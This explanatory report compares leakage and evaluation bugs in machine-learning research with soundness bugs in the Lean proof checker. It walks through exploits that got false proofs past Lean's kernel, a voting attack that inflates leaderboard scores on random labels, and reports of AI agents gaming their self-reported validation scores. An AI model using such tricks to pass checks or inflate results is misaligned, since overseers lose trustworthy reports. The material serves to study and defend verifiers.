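# Data leakage and evaluation bugs in automated machine-learning research, compared with loopholes in proof checkers

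## How a formal proof is checked and how a machine-learning result is checked

Mathematics and machine learning both use programs to decide whether a piece of work has succeeded. In mathematics the program is a proof checker, which reads a proof in a formal language and accepts it only if every step follows by the rules of logic. In machine learning it is usually an evaluation script, which runs a trained model on examples with known answers and prints a score. Software engineers use test suites, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the correct ones. All of these programs are called *verifiers*.

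*Reward hacking* means getting credit from a verifier without achieving what it was built to measure. The name comes from the numerical reward that steers an AI system during training. The term includes shortcuts that a program finds by accident as well as those it searches for. In Lean, the proof checker most popular among mathematicians, a false proof can pass only by exploiting a flaw in the checker or a mistake in the statement to be proved. A machine-learning score can be wrong in more ways, most of which produce no error message. The comparison matters because AI agents, programs that plan and carry out long tasks on a computer, now do a growing share of machine-learning research. People usually use a score to decide which of the agents' results to keep.

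### What a test score measures

To build a machine-learning model that sorts chest X-rays into healthy and diseased, for example, developers start with several thousand X-rays labelled by doctors and divide them into a training set, a validation set and a test set. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers fit the labels in the training set. The developers then compare several versions of the model on the validation set and keep the best one. They use the test set only at the end, and report the model's score on it.

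Researchers split their data into training, validation and test sets because a model can memorise its training set, so a high score there shows very little. The validation score is also inflated, though less, because picking the best of fifty versions partly means picking the luckiest. Only the test set is *held-out data*, meaning data that play no role in training or model selection, so the score on it estimates how the model will do on new cases.

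The evaluation script feeds each test input to the model, compares each output with the right answer and reduces all the comparisons to one number. The rule for that reduction is the metric. The simplest metric is accuracy, the share of right answers. For a model $f$ and $n$ test cases, each with an input $x_i$ and a right answer $y_i$, it is

$$\hat{A} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i],$$

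where the bracket counts as 1 if the model's answer is right and as 0 if it is wrong. If the test cases are a random sample of the cases that the model will meet in use, and if nothing about them has influenced $f$, then $\hat{A}$ equals the model's true accuracy $A$ on average, with a standard error of $\sqrt{A(1-A)/n}$. With 1,000 test cases and a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error is about 0.95 percentage points. Two models a point apart may therefore be equally good, even when everybody has done everything right. Both of those ifs concern matters outside the script, which computes $\hat{A}$ in exactly the same way when they are false.

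*Train-test leakage* occurs when information about the test data reaches the model during training, feature preparation (turning raw data into the model's inputs) or model selection. Suppose the X-ray collection holds several images of each patient and its makers split it at random by image, so many patients appear in both the training and test sets. The model can then score well by recognising individual ribcages, which will not help with new patients.

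Large language models are prone to a form of data leakage called *contamination*, because they learn from text that crawlers copy from much of the web. Contamination means that the questions or answers of a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, which different groups use to compare their models) reach a model through its training corpus or through a search it makes during the test. For example, if somebody posts solutions to a programming benchmark on a public forum and the forum is part of a training corpus a year later, a model trained on that corpus can recall solutions that it could not have worked out.

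An *evaluation bug* is an error in the code that computes or reports a score, which makes the score differ from what its label describes. For example, a script might drop every test case where it cannot read the model's output, then divide the number of right answers by the number of cases left. A model with 60 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 20 unreadable ones would then score 75% instead of 60%.

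With a *metric artifact*, the code does what its author intended, but the metric's definition or computation gives different scores to equally good models. For example, researchers often score a machine translation by counting the word sequences it shares with a human reference translation. If the reference uses British spelling, a system that writes "colour" scores higher than an equally good system that writes "color".

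The two kinds of result also differ in what a reviewer needs to see. A research agent hands in a *submission*, which consists of the final code, model, score and report. It does not include the *trajectory*, the full record of the agent's run, with its commands, their outputs and any recorded reasoning. A reviewer can check a finished Lean proof without the trajectory because the proof contains everything the checker needs, but the validity of a machine-learning score depends on how the agent produced it.

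### How Lean checks a proof

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice, a computer does the checking. People used to write formal proofs by hand, and the one for the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and ran to about 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days. Nobody reads 13 million lines, so confidence in such a proof has to come from the checking.

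A Lean user writes definitions, a statement and a proof in a fairly readable language. Lean translates the proof into a long, explicit object in its underlying logic, and the *kernel* checks that object. The kernel is the small program inside a proof assistant that accepts or rejects each finished proof. Bugs in the rest of Lean do little harm, because whatever it produces still has to pass the kernel. An *axiom* is a statement that a formal proof assumes without proving. A user can write the keyword `sorry` as a placeholder for a missing proof and fill it in later.

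The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes a series of increasingly strict checks. Which check a reader needs depends on who wrote the proof. The reference classifies code as honest if it was written to produce a valid proof, even if it contains mistakes, and as malicious if it was written to mislead the user or exploit a bug. It treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious as a precaution, which implies nothing about the AI system's intent.

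For everyday work, the developers consider it enough to check for two blue check marks, which appear in the editor beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof. The marks guard against unfinished proofs, an open `sorry` in the theorem itself, and accidental bugs in tactics, the small programs that write parts of a proof automatically. However, the marks still appear if the theorem depends on a lemma whose proof has been left out with `sorry`.

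The Lean command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists every axiom on which the theorem depends, directly or through other theorems. Three axioms are standard and benign: `propext`, which makes logically equivalent statements equal; `Classical.choice`, a form of the axiom of choice; and `Quot.sound`, which lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as equal. If a proof is unfinished, the list includes `sorryAx`. Any other name is an assumption that somebody has added, and the theorem is only as reliable as that assumption.

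A determined author can get round this as well. Lean users can write metaprograms, which run while Lean processes their files, and a metaprogram can add a theorem to Lean's records without passing it through the kernel. The remedy is a tool called `lean4checker`, which reads the definitions and proofs that Lean has stored on disk and replays them through the kernel. However, it doesn't check that the stored files are well formed, and an attacker can craft malformed ones. Building someone else's project also runs their code, which could compromise the computer before any check begins.

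Lean has a tool called *comparator* for checking proofs from a hostile author. A trusted person writes a challenge file that states the theorem, with `sorry` in place of the proof, and the other party supplies a solution file with the same theorem and a proof. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, an environment whose code should not be able to affect the rest of the machine, and exports the finished proof as inert data. It then checks, outside the sandbox, that the two statements match exactly, including every definition behind them, that the proof uses only the permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. The `--paranoid` option runs several independently written kernels, so a bug must be present in all of them to let an invalid proof through.

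Even then, according to the developers, people must trust that Lean's logic is sound, that comparator's own code and the sandbox work correctly, and that the kernels don't all share a bug. They must also trust that the theorem statement in the challenge file contains no human error and isn't presented misleadingly. This last requirement is the most similar to the problems in machine learning.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

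A kernel can establish that a proof proves a given formal statement, but not that the statement means what people take it to mean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a two-line example. The code defines Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n \geq 3$, $a^n + b^n$ differs from $c^n$. The code compiles, but the claim is false because zero is a natural number in Lean and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$.

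This slip does little damage because it makes the statement false, and a working kernel will never accept a proof of a false statement. Mistakenly adding a condition that no numbers can satisfy would be worse, because a proof of a line or two would then pass every kernel without establishing anything about Fermat's equation.

A Lean expert would spot the zero at a glance, but not all statements are so short. The Xena post describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, that depends on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. The company Axiom announced that its AI had proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean. The meaning of that theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that an AI system wrote, and Buzzard had not met anybody who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that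 the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

Of 290 results that OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026, around 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, while its code proves the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that it compiled would have wrongly concluded that it did.

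Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that when an AI system translates a proof from ordinary mathematical prose into Lean, the prose proof may be wrong even if Lean accepts the translation, because the translator may have changed the argument. They prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is harder than any problem in a standard hierarchy of uncomputable problems, which includes the halting problem. They also show that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow does not follow the written proof. The uncomputability result concerns the general problem and does not measure how often a competent translator fails, so the examples are better evidence of the practical risk. Even if the written proof is wrong, the theorem is true provided that Lean accepts the formal proof, the formal statement is right and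 the kernel is sound.

### What one command can expose

A false proof that relies on a bad axiom is among the easiest faults to catch. Trail of Bits, a security company, gives an example in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. Its engineers had found that a Lean function for extracting part of a text behaved differently in Lean's logic than in its compiled version, which runs directly on the processor. When asked for a one-byte piece at an extremely distant position, the function as defined in the logic returns an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole original text. Lean lets a proof use the result of compiled code, so the engineers could prove that the same piece of text was both empty and not empty. Any statement can be proved from a contradiction, so they could also prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and the blue check marks for an accepted proof appeared.

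When a proof relies on compiled code, Lean records that reliance as an axiom. When the engineers ran `#print axioms`, the list showed the three standard names and a fourth containing `native_decide`. Anyone who knows that the list should have three entries can see the problem without reading the proof. The check takes one command and a few seconds, and its result does not depend on the judgement of the person who runs it. It is the standard against which this report compares faults in machine-learning results.

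### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Bugs in the kernel are much harder to catch, and one public example involved the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, made with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false.

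Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator and chief architect, describes what followed in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the Collatz proof to a short proof of `False`, the statement in Lean that is never true, and reported a bug in the kernel. De Moura's team pushed a fix one hour after the report, and a corrected version of Lean is dated the same day.

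The bug was in how the kernel handled nested inductive types. A user defines an inductive type by listing the ways to build it, and the type is nested when it appears inside another one, as with a tree whose branches form a list of trees. The kernel builds a simpler auxiliary type and checks that instead. If the original definition had a parameter that none of its parts mentioned, the simplification dropped the parameter and the kernel never checked it. An attacker could put a meaningless expression there and derive `False` from it. Ordinary Lean source code could not do this, because the part of Lean that reads source code does check the parameter. Kumar's proof bypassed that part by using a metaprogram to pass the definition to the kernel.

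Printing the axioms did not expose the bug. Jonathan Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, used it to prove that 0 = 1, and Lean reported that the theorem depended on no axioms. The false proof was accepted because the kernel failed to check part of it, not because it relied on an improper assumption. Re-checking the stored proof did not expose the bug either, because the replay used the same faulty kernel.

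Comparator alone failed for much the same reason. In the release note for the fix, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), Lean's developers warned that an author could exploit the bug even if the proof had to go through comparator. A false proof of this kind can have the right statement and no forbidden axioms, so only the kernel could reject it, and the bug was in the kernel. Comparator's isolation does stop other attacks. Less than a week earlier, the developers had fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the same reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), that bug only worked for a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, and comparator keeps the two apart. The Collatz bug didn't require a program in the kernel's process, because the bad definition survived the export to inert data.

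A second kernel, nanoda, should have caught the error. Chris Bailey wrote it independently in the programming language Rust, and it did check the parameter that Lean's kernel skipped. But the version that accepted the Collatz proof was a week old and had a bug of its own. When an expression took a field out of a data structure, that version did not verify that the structure was of the right type. The nonsense in Kumar's proof was an expression of this kind. Lean's kernel never examined it, and nanoda examined it but accepted it. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug separately, and Bailey's project had a fix a week before anybody reported the bug in Lean, so an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the proof. Kumar believes that the timing was a coincidence, but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report.

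Lawrence Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, wrote on 30 July that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compared the arrangement to towing a spare car that breaks down together with the first. Paulson is a main author of Isabelle, a rival proof assistant with a different design, and admitted that Isabelle has had such bugs too. Two days later de Moura had some evidence on the other side. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had searched the Lean kernel with an AI system specialised in computer security and found several more mistakes, all of which nanoda caught. Paulson's observation about practice may still hold, because these bugs came from a deliberate search and not from a proof that anybody had put forward as genuine. They do show that the two kernels usually fail in different places.

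A second checker does not always catch a kernel bug. Release notes in the Lean Language Reference describe a later bug with a false proof that nanoda also accepted. They also describe one found by Selsam, which shows how obscure these bugs can be. The kernel recorded which expressions it had found equal and linked the results, so that if *a* equals *b* and *b* equals *c*, it took *a* to equal *c*. But its equality test is cautious and sometimes fails for expressions that are in fact equal. The kernel could therefore accept two expressions as equal through the linked results when the direct test would fail, so its result depended on the order of earlier comparisons. A carefully built input used this to prove `False`.

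Lean's developers responded by adding more kernels, including some that come with proofs about their algorithms. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that Lean now includes four kernels besides the official one. Under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, Anthropic's model Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and a proof that its algorithm never accepts a contradiction if ordinary set theory is consistent. A faulty compiler could still make the compiled program depart from that algorithm, so Breitner had an AI system translate con-leche into Rust, which has a different compiler, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm.

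The Collatz exploit has become a test case. The Lean Kernel Arena is a public site that runs many checkers on sample proofs whose correct verdicts are known. On its *Test "nested-unused-param"*, the core of Kumar's trick, 15 of 19 entries now reject the false proof. Two accept it: an old version of the official kernel and a program that only reads the file without checking it. Of the other two, one crashed and one gave no verdict. Researchers can use collections like this to measure a check as they would a medical test, by its *recall*, the share of faulty items it flags, and its *false-alarm rate*, the share of sound items it flags by mistake. Both measures are needed, since a checker that rejected everything would have perfect recall.

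None of these episodes involved an AI system cheating on its own initiative. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without explicit instructions, only publicity stunts that made it look that way.

### The Riemann hypothesis, checked in a day

The largest trial of this machinery so far began on 20 November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, 17 million lines long. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are distributed. On 21 November, the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of formal mathematics, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

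The certificate answers four questions that Buzzard had asked on the Xena blog nine days earlier: whether the formal statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether the code proves that statement rather than a different one, and whether the proof is valid.

The community was lucky that the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was in Mathlib before the proof existed. Experts in Lean and in number theory had already vetted it, and it is one line of code built on widely used definitions. It states that if zeta is zero at $s$, and $s$ is neither 1 nor one of the trivial zeros $-2, -4, -6, \dots$, then the real part of $s$ is 1/2. To check that the 17 million lines of code proved exactly this statement, volunteers wrote a separate file that contained only the statement and imported only Mathlib. They compared it with Alpöge's theorem using two independent tools, comparator and a comparison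 mode of con-leche. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof.

Andrew Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) includes a running table of results that gives a sense of the work involved. The exported proof is about 62 gigabytes. By the evening of the release, all 175,187 modules had compiled, and the list of axioms contained only the three standard ones. Nanoda had accepted the whole proof after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche after a little over three minutes on 64. The versions of con-leche and con-ron shipped with the current Lean release could not process the proof because it contained a kind of definition they did not yet support. They declined the proof, which is different from rejecting it, and a newer con-leche processed it without trouble. Comparator's run was still going that evening, and the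 community could report its result the next day.

This took about a day for 17 million lines that nobody had read. It was fast because a sound proof has to satisfy every checker, so people could run the checkers side by side on the same file, and because only the short statement needed human judgement.

Two specialists in formal verification have a public bet on whether a false proof would be found out as quickly. They made the one-year bet after the Collatz affair, for $256 payable to charity. One of them expects somebody to publish an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator but has a flaw that takes at least 48 hours to discover, even though at least two experienced Lean programmers examine and discuss the proof. The flaw could be a bug in Lean or a subtle mistake in the statement.

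The bettor in favour argues that AI companies have good reason to train their models by rewarding proofs that Lean accepts, and that models that learn from a reward tend to find ways of getting it without doing the work. The opponent, who writes Lean metaprograms for a living, concedes most of this and expects more kernel bugs and more AI systems that exploit them. The two disagree about how well such an exploit can be hidden. Tampering with Lean takes unusual commands that an expert can search for, and any proof that passes comparator exists as an inert file that anyone can load into a fresh copy of Lean and examine. The Collatz exploit was brittle in this way, because Lean reports an error when its bad definition is written out as ordinary source code, before the definition reaches the kernel.

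The Collatz proof stood for three days before the bug report, longer than 48 hours, though some of that time may have passed before any expert looked at it. Length could favour the pessimist, since a small trick is much harder to find in 100 million lines than in a thousand. The bet's opponent admits that the case against it is weakest for misstatements, where the proof is valid and there is no exploit to find.

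## Why a test score can mislead when nothing in the code is wrong

A proof's validity doesn't depend on how it was produced. A mathematician may have found it on the ten-thousandth attempt or copied it from someone else, but the finished file is enough to check whether each step follows from the earlier ones. No kernel can catch a misstated theorem, but a careful reader can find it in the file.

The strength of a test score as evidence depends on how the developers arrived at the model. Suppose two teams submit identical model files, which score 54% on a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The first team trained one model and tested it once. A model that guessed would do that well only about 6 times in 1,000, so the score is good evidence that the model has learned something. The second team trained 100 models, tested them all and submitted the best. The best of 100 guessers scores 54% on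 average, so the second team's score is no evidence of learning. The files are identical, so they will do equally well on new questions. But a reviewer who sees only the second team's file and doesn't know about the other 99 models will trust its score far too much.

Inspecting the submission alone therefore cannot rule out leakage. A check that uses only the submission must give both teams the same result, so it either passes the second team or fails the first. Inspection can still find leakage that leaves traces in the submission, such as a training script that opens the test label file.

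Rerunning the code may not reveal the problem either. *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) lists 44 ways to inflate a result, and several of them need no faulty code. One is to train a model with many random seeds (a seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training) and keep the best. The paper cites a spurious gain of 1.82% from picking the best of 10,000 seeds. The submission would contain only that seed, so anyone who reran the code would get the same model and score.

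A reviewer can test a model on fresh data without knowing how it was developed. If the reviewer collects new test cases after the model is final, those cases cannot have influenced it, and 1,000 of them give its accuracy to within about three percentage points. In this respect, fresh data check a score the way a proof checker's kernel checks a proof, regardless of how it was produced. But collecting the data costs money and, in medicine, can take years. The data also stop being fresh once somebody uses the result to improve the model. And measuring the model's accuracy does not fully establish whether the first score was free of leakage, because sampling error could hide the effect of a small leak.

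### Scoring 79% on coin flips

A test set of 1,000 yes-or-no questions whose right answers came from tossing a fair coin shows how large the effect can be. No model can average better than 50% on new questions of this kind, which is why *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) included such a task in its tests of AI agents.

A predictor that also tosses a coin gets each question right with probability 1/2. Over 1,000 questions, it gets 500 right on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1000 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12} \approx 15.8$, or 1.58 percentage points. Such scores closely follow a bell curve, and the highest of 100 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 100 random predictors therefore scores about $50 + 2.5 \times 1.58 \approx 54\%$.

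Combining the predictors works much better than picking one. If a predictor scores 48%, swapping its yeses and noes raises its score to 52%. Doing this for every predictor that scores below 50% brings them all to at least 50%. A bell-curve variable is on average $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$ standard deviations from its mean, so the average score is now $50 + 0.80 \times 1.58 \approx 51.26\%$.

Now let all 100 vote on each question. On average 51.26 votes are right, with a standard deviation of about 5, and a majority needs more than 50. The average is 0.25 standard deviations above that line, and a bell-curve variable lands above such a line 60% of the time. The vote therefore scores about 60%. With 1,000 predictors, the average is 512.6 right votes with a standard deviation of 15.8. That is 0.80 standard deviations above the line at 500, and the vote scores about 79%. For $k$ predictors and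 $n$ questions, with a coin toss to break ties, the expected score is

$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a bell-curve variable is less than $z$ standard deviations above its mean.

| Random predictors tried | Best single predictor | Majority vote after reversals | Either one on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 53% | 50% |
| 100 | 54% | 60% | 50% |
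| 1,000 | 55% | 79% | 50% |

On new questions every predictor is still tossing a coin, reversed or not, and so is the majority.

The idea comes from *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), which proves that the gain grows in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$ until it becomes large. The paper's version drops the predictors that score below half instead of reversing them, which by the same calculation gives about 57% with 100 predictors and 71% with 1,000. Nobody in this example reads a test label, and the evaluation script computes every score correctly. All the information about the labels comes from the scores. An analyst could do something similar in good faith, because averaging the models that did best in validation is a standard technique.

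### Choosing the next model from earlier scores

Statisticians have long known how to allow for many comparisons when an analyst fixes the candidate models in advance. For 1,000 such models and 1,000 test cases, a standard inequality puts every score within about 7 points of the model's true accuracy, with 95% confidence. The vote's score was off by 29 points because the analyst built the vote from the scores of the other 1,000 models, so the bound did not cover it. Each predictor could be reversed or not, so the analyst might have ended up with any of $2^{1000}$ votes.

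*Adaptive data analysis* is the study of what happens when earlier results on a dataset determine what the analyst tries on it next. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed how this can inflate a test score. They made a training set and a held-out set of 10,000 cases each, and gave every case 10,000 random attributes and a coin-flip label. Their simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, beyond a minimum strength, and built a classifier from the 500 strongest. The classifier scored over 63% on both sets, although its true accuracy was 50%. The held-out set was no longer an independent test because the analyst had already used it to choose attributes, a step that looks like a precaution. Dwork and colleagues note that cross-validation, which rotates the roles of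 training and validation data, would not have solved the problem.

The same paper gives a way to bound the damage by counting information. If everything that the analyst has learned about the held-out data fits into $b$ bits, the analyst can have arrived at no more than $2^b$ different models. With probability $1-\delta$, all of them have scores within

$$\sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

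of the truth, in the direction that flatters the model. With 1,000 test cases and 95% confidence, ten yes-or-no answers can inflate a score by at most about 7 points and a hundred by at most 19. In the coin-flip example the analyst needed one bit per predictor, namely whether it scored above or below half, and 100 of them gained 10 points.

### Rationing the feedback

If the harm comes from information in the scores, whoever keeps the test set can release less of it. Dwork and colleagues do this with an algorithm called Thresholdout, which gives the analyst only indirect access to the held-out data. The analyst submits a quantity to check, such as a model's accuracy, and the algorithm computes it on both the training set and the held-out set. If the two values differ by less than a threshold of a few points, with some random noise added to the comparison, the algorithm returns the training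 value, and the analyst learns only that this value holds up on the held-out data. If they differ by more, the algorithm returns the held-out value with noise added and reduces a budget by one. When the budget reaches zero, the algorithm stops answering.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a set of methods for publishing statistics without revealing much about any one person in the data. Here the noise keeps the answers from depending much on any one test case, so the analyst cannot fit a model to individual cases. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number that reveal overfitting grows more slowly than the square of that size. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) presents this as a way to validate many analyses without collecting costly new data each time.

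With 1,000 questions and a budget of ten, the theorem's constants require about 70 million held-out cases to guarantee answers accurate to within 5 points with 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues did not intend those settings for direct use, and looser ones prevented the overfitting in their own experiment with 10,000 cases. In that experiment, the reported accuracy could still be off by up to 4 points, the threshold they had chosen.

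Blum and Hardt's Ladder method is for leaderboards, where only the best result so far matters. When a new submission beats the best published score by more than a set margin, the Ladder publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so the participant learns only that the submission was not clearly better.

The Ladder publishes a new score only when it beats the previous best by a set margin. Because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, a margin of 5 points allows only about 20 improvements, regardless of the number of submissions. For 1,000 submissions, recording which ones improved and their scores takes at most about 360 bits, so the counting argument applies. With $k$ submissions and $n$ test labels, the published best is, with high probability, within a constant times $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$ of the true accuracy of the best submission. Under ordinary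 leaderboard scoring, the error can grow as $\sqrt{k/n}$, so the Ladder stays accurate over exponentially more submissions. When Blum and Hardt tried the voting attack on 4,000 labels, the ordinary leaderboard's error grew quickly with the number of submissions, while the Ladder's stayed close to what chance alone would produce.

This limits participants' feedback, since they can't tell a near miss from a very poor result and may never learn that they have made a small but real improvement. The organiser also needs more data. By the theorem, a leaderboard with a 5-point margin needs about 50,000 test cases to be within 10 points of the truth after 1,000 submissions, with 95% confidence. Halving the error takes roughly eight times as many cases, compared with four times for an untouched test set. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) reduced the factor of eight to less than six with a randomised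 version, and showed that doing still better would mean solving a harder problem on which researchers had been stuck for years. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) adds that the amount of data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. The same would apply to one developer's agents if each had its own ladder and they pooled what they learned.

Neither method prevents a model from specialising in the kind of question in a benchmark. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design*, a textbook chapter, points out that a perfectly hidden test set protects only its own items. A developer who knows how the organisers generate questions can train for that kind of question without learning anything about the specific test items. Fresh data from the same source don't prevent this either.

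### New test sets for old benchmarks

The mathematics describes the worst case. Machine learning offered a good chance to see what happens in practice, because thousands of researchers spent years tuning their models on the same few public test sets. The best known is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images. They closely followed the original procedures, including the source of the images and the instructions for labellers.

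Every model did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. Sampling error could explain about one point. The rest could mean that models had adapted to the old test images or that the new images were harder. Results from a single model can't distinguish these explanations, so Recht and colleagues compared many models from a decade of research. If adaptation were the cause, later models should have lost the most, since they came after years of tuning on the same images, but they lost less. AlexNet, an early neural network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, while the best model on the old ImageNet set fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The ranking of models hardly changed, and each extra point on the old set went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10.

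Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, the scores almost exactly matched the original ones. The comparison can't exclude some inflation that is the same for all models, but it makes large and growing inflation very unlikely. It also shows a limit of testing on fresh data. A careful team tried to reproduce a test set and shifted the scores by 11 points or more, so a reviewer who tested one model on the new images could easily have accused its makers of leakage.

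Competitions on Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning contests, avoid this difficulty. Kaggle usually splits each test set at random into two parts. Participants see their scores on the public part throughout the contest, and scores on the private part decide the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions, and found little sign of overfitting. In the four largest contests scored by accuracy, the public and private scores of the top tenth of submissions differed by about one point at most.

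One of those four, on speech recognition, had 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public test cases. If the labels had been coin flips and one person had controlled all the submissions, the voting attack would have scored about 99% on the public cases. The best actual submissions did slightly better on the private cases than on the public ones.

Some contests were exceptions. The largest gap came from one whose split was not random. Another had about 4,000 test cases recorded from only seven people, and a third had a public test set of 90 cases. A stricter statistical test also found more irregularities among the top submissions than chance would produce, though their effect was small. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 cases as a reasonable minimum for a test set, and they doubt that limiting reuse of a test set helps much in practice.

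One reason may be that people seldom try to extract the test labels. Blum and Hardt observe that an analyst who uses the test set only to check whether a new model scores well above the previous best is in effect running the Ladder algorithm by hand.

Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote that paper, has since written a book on benchmarks (2026) and summarises its argument in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. According to statistical theory, researchers should lock test sets away, but they put them on the internet. Hardt writes that benchmarks should have failed but worked because model rankings carry over from one dataset to another, even though accuracy figures do not. The most extreme check, *ImageNot* (2024), used a dataset deliberately made different from ImageNet and found much the same ranking. Hardt doesn't draw the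 same conclusion about language models. Nobody outside the developers knows what these models were trained on, so a worse model may rank higher because it has seen more of the test material.

### Research agents on MLE-bench

Making many attempts does not always lead to serious overfitting. Kaggle's largest accuracy contest had over 35,000 submissions without it, but they came from many separate teams, each of which knew that a private test would decide the result. AI agents differ from those teams in how they can use their attempts. One agent can try hundreds of variants on one validation set, keep every score and combine the best models. If several agents share their results, they are in effect one analyst making all of those attempts.

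MLE-bench tests agents on past Kaggle competitions and awards medals by their scores on a hidden test set. An agent normally chooses its final submission by a validation score. Toledo and colleagues (2025) found that choosing by the test score instead would raise agents' medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points, as reported in *AIRA_2* (2026). *AIRA_2* attributes the gap to agents gaming their self-reported scores and using the same validation set both to guide the search and to choose the final submission. It adds that errors and noise in running the experiments often corrupt the scores as well.

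The gap reflects luck as well as overfitting. Choosing by the test score favours submissions that were lucky on the test set, just as the best of 100 guessers scores 54%. Some gap would therefore appear even if the validation scores were unbiased. Medals also depend on fixed cut-offs, so a small difference in accuracy can decide whether a submission earns one. The gap is best read as an upper limit on what better selection could gain, not as a measure of how much the validation scores were inflated.

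In MLE-bench, the hidden test set reveals the error, and the agent loses medals. Much other research has no hidden test set, so the reported result is the validation score, including whatever inflation the search has added.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) applies the counting argument to a research agent that repeatedly edits a training script, trains a model and asks for its score on one validation set. It argues that the score can't be far too high if the agent's changes to the script fit into few tokens, the chunks of text that language models read and write. If the final script differs from the starting script by 50 tokens, and each token carries at most 16 bits, there are at most $2^{800}$ possible scripts. With 100,000 validation cases, the score of the resulting model is then at most about 5 points too high, with 95% confidence, however many variants the agent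 tried. The bound assumes that the script trains only on the training data and that the agent knew nothing about the validation cases when it started. A reviewer can check the first assumption by reading the script, but the second depends on what the agent's underlying language model learned from its training corpus.

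## Surveys of leakage in published research by people

The limits on how far a score can be inflated hold only if the model never trains on the test data. Scientists often broke that condition by accident long before AI agents ran experiments. Other scientists have since audited the published papers, and these audits are the main evidence on how common leakage is and how long it lasts.

The best-known collection of audits is *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023). Kapoor and Narayanan looked for reviews in which specialists had examined machine-learning papers in their own field and reported errors. They found 22 such reviews in 17 fields. All 22 reported leakage, and together they covered 294 affected papers.

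The papers were not a random sample. Each field has its own names for the same mistakes, so no search could find all the reviews, and most of the reviewers had read only the papers, not the code. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore called their count a lower bound. By May 2024, the count on their project site, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had risen to 648 papers, identified in 41 reviews across 30 fields.

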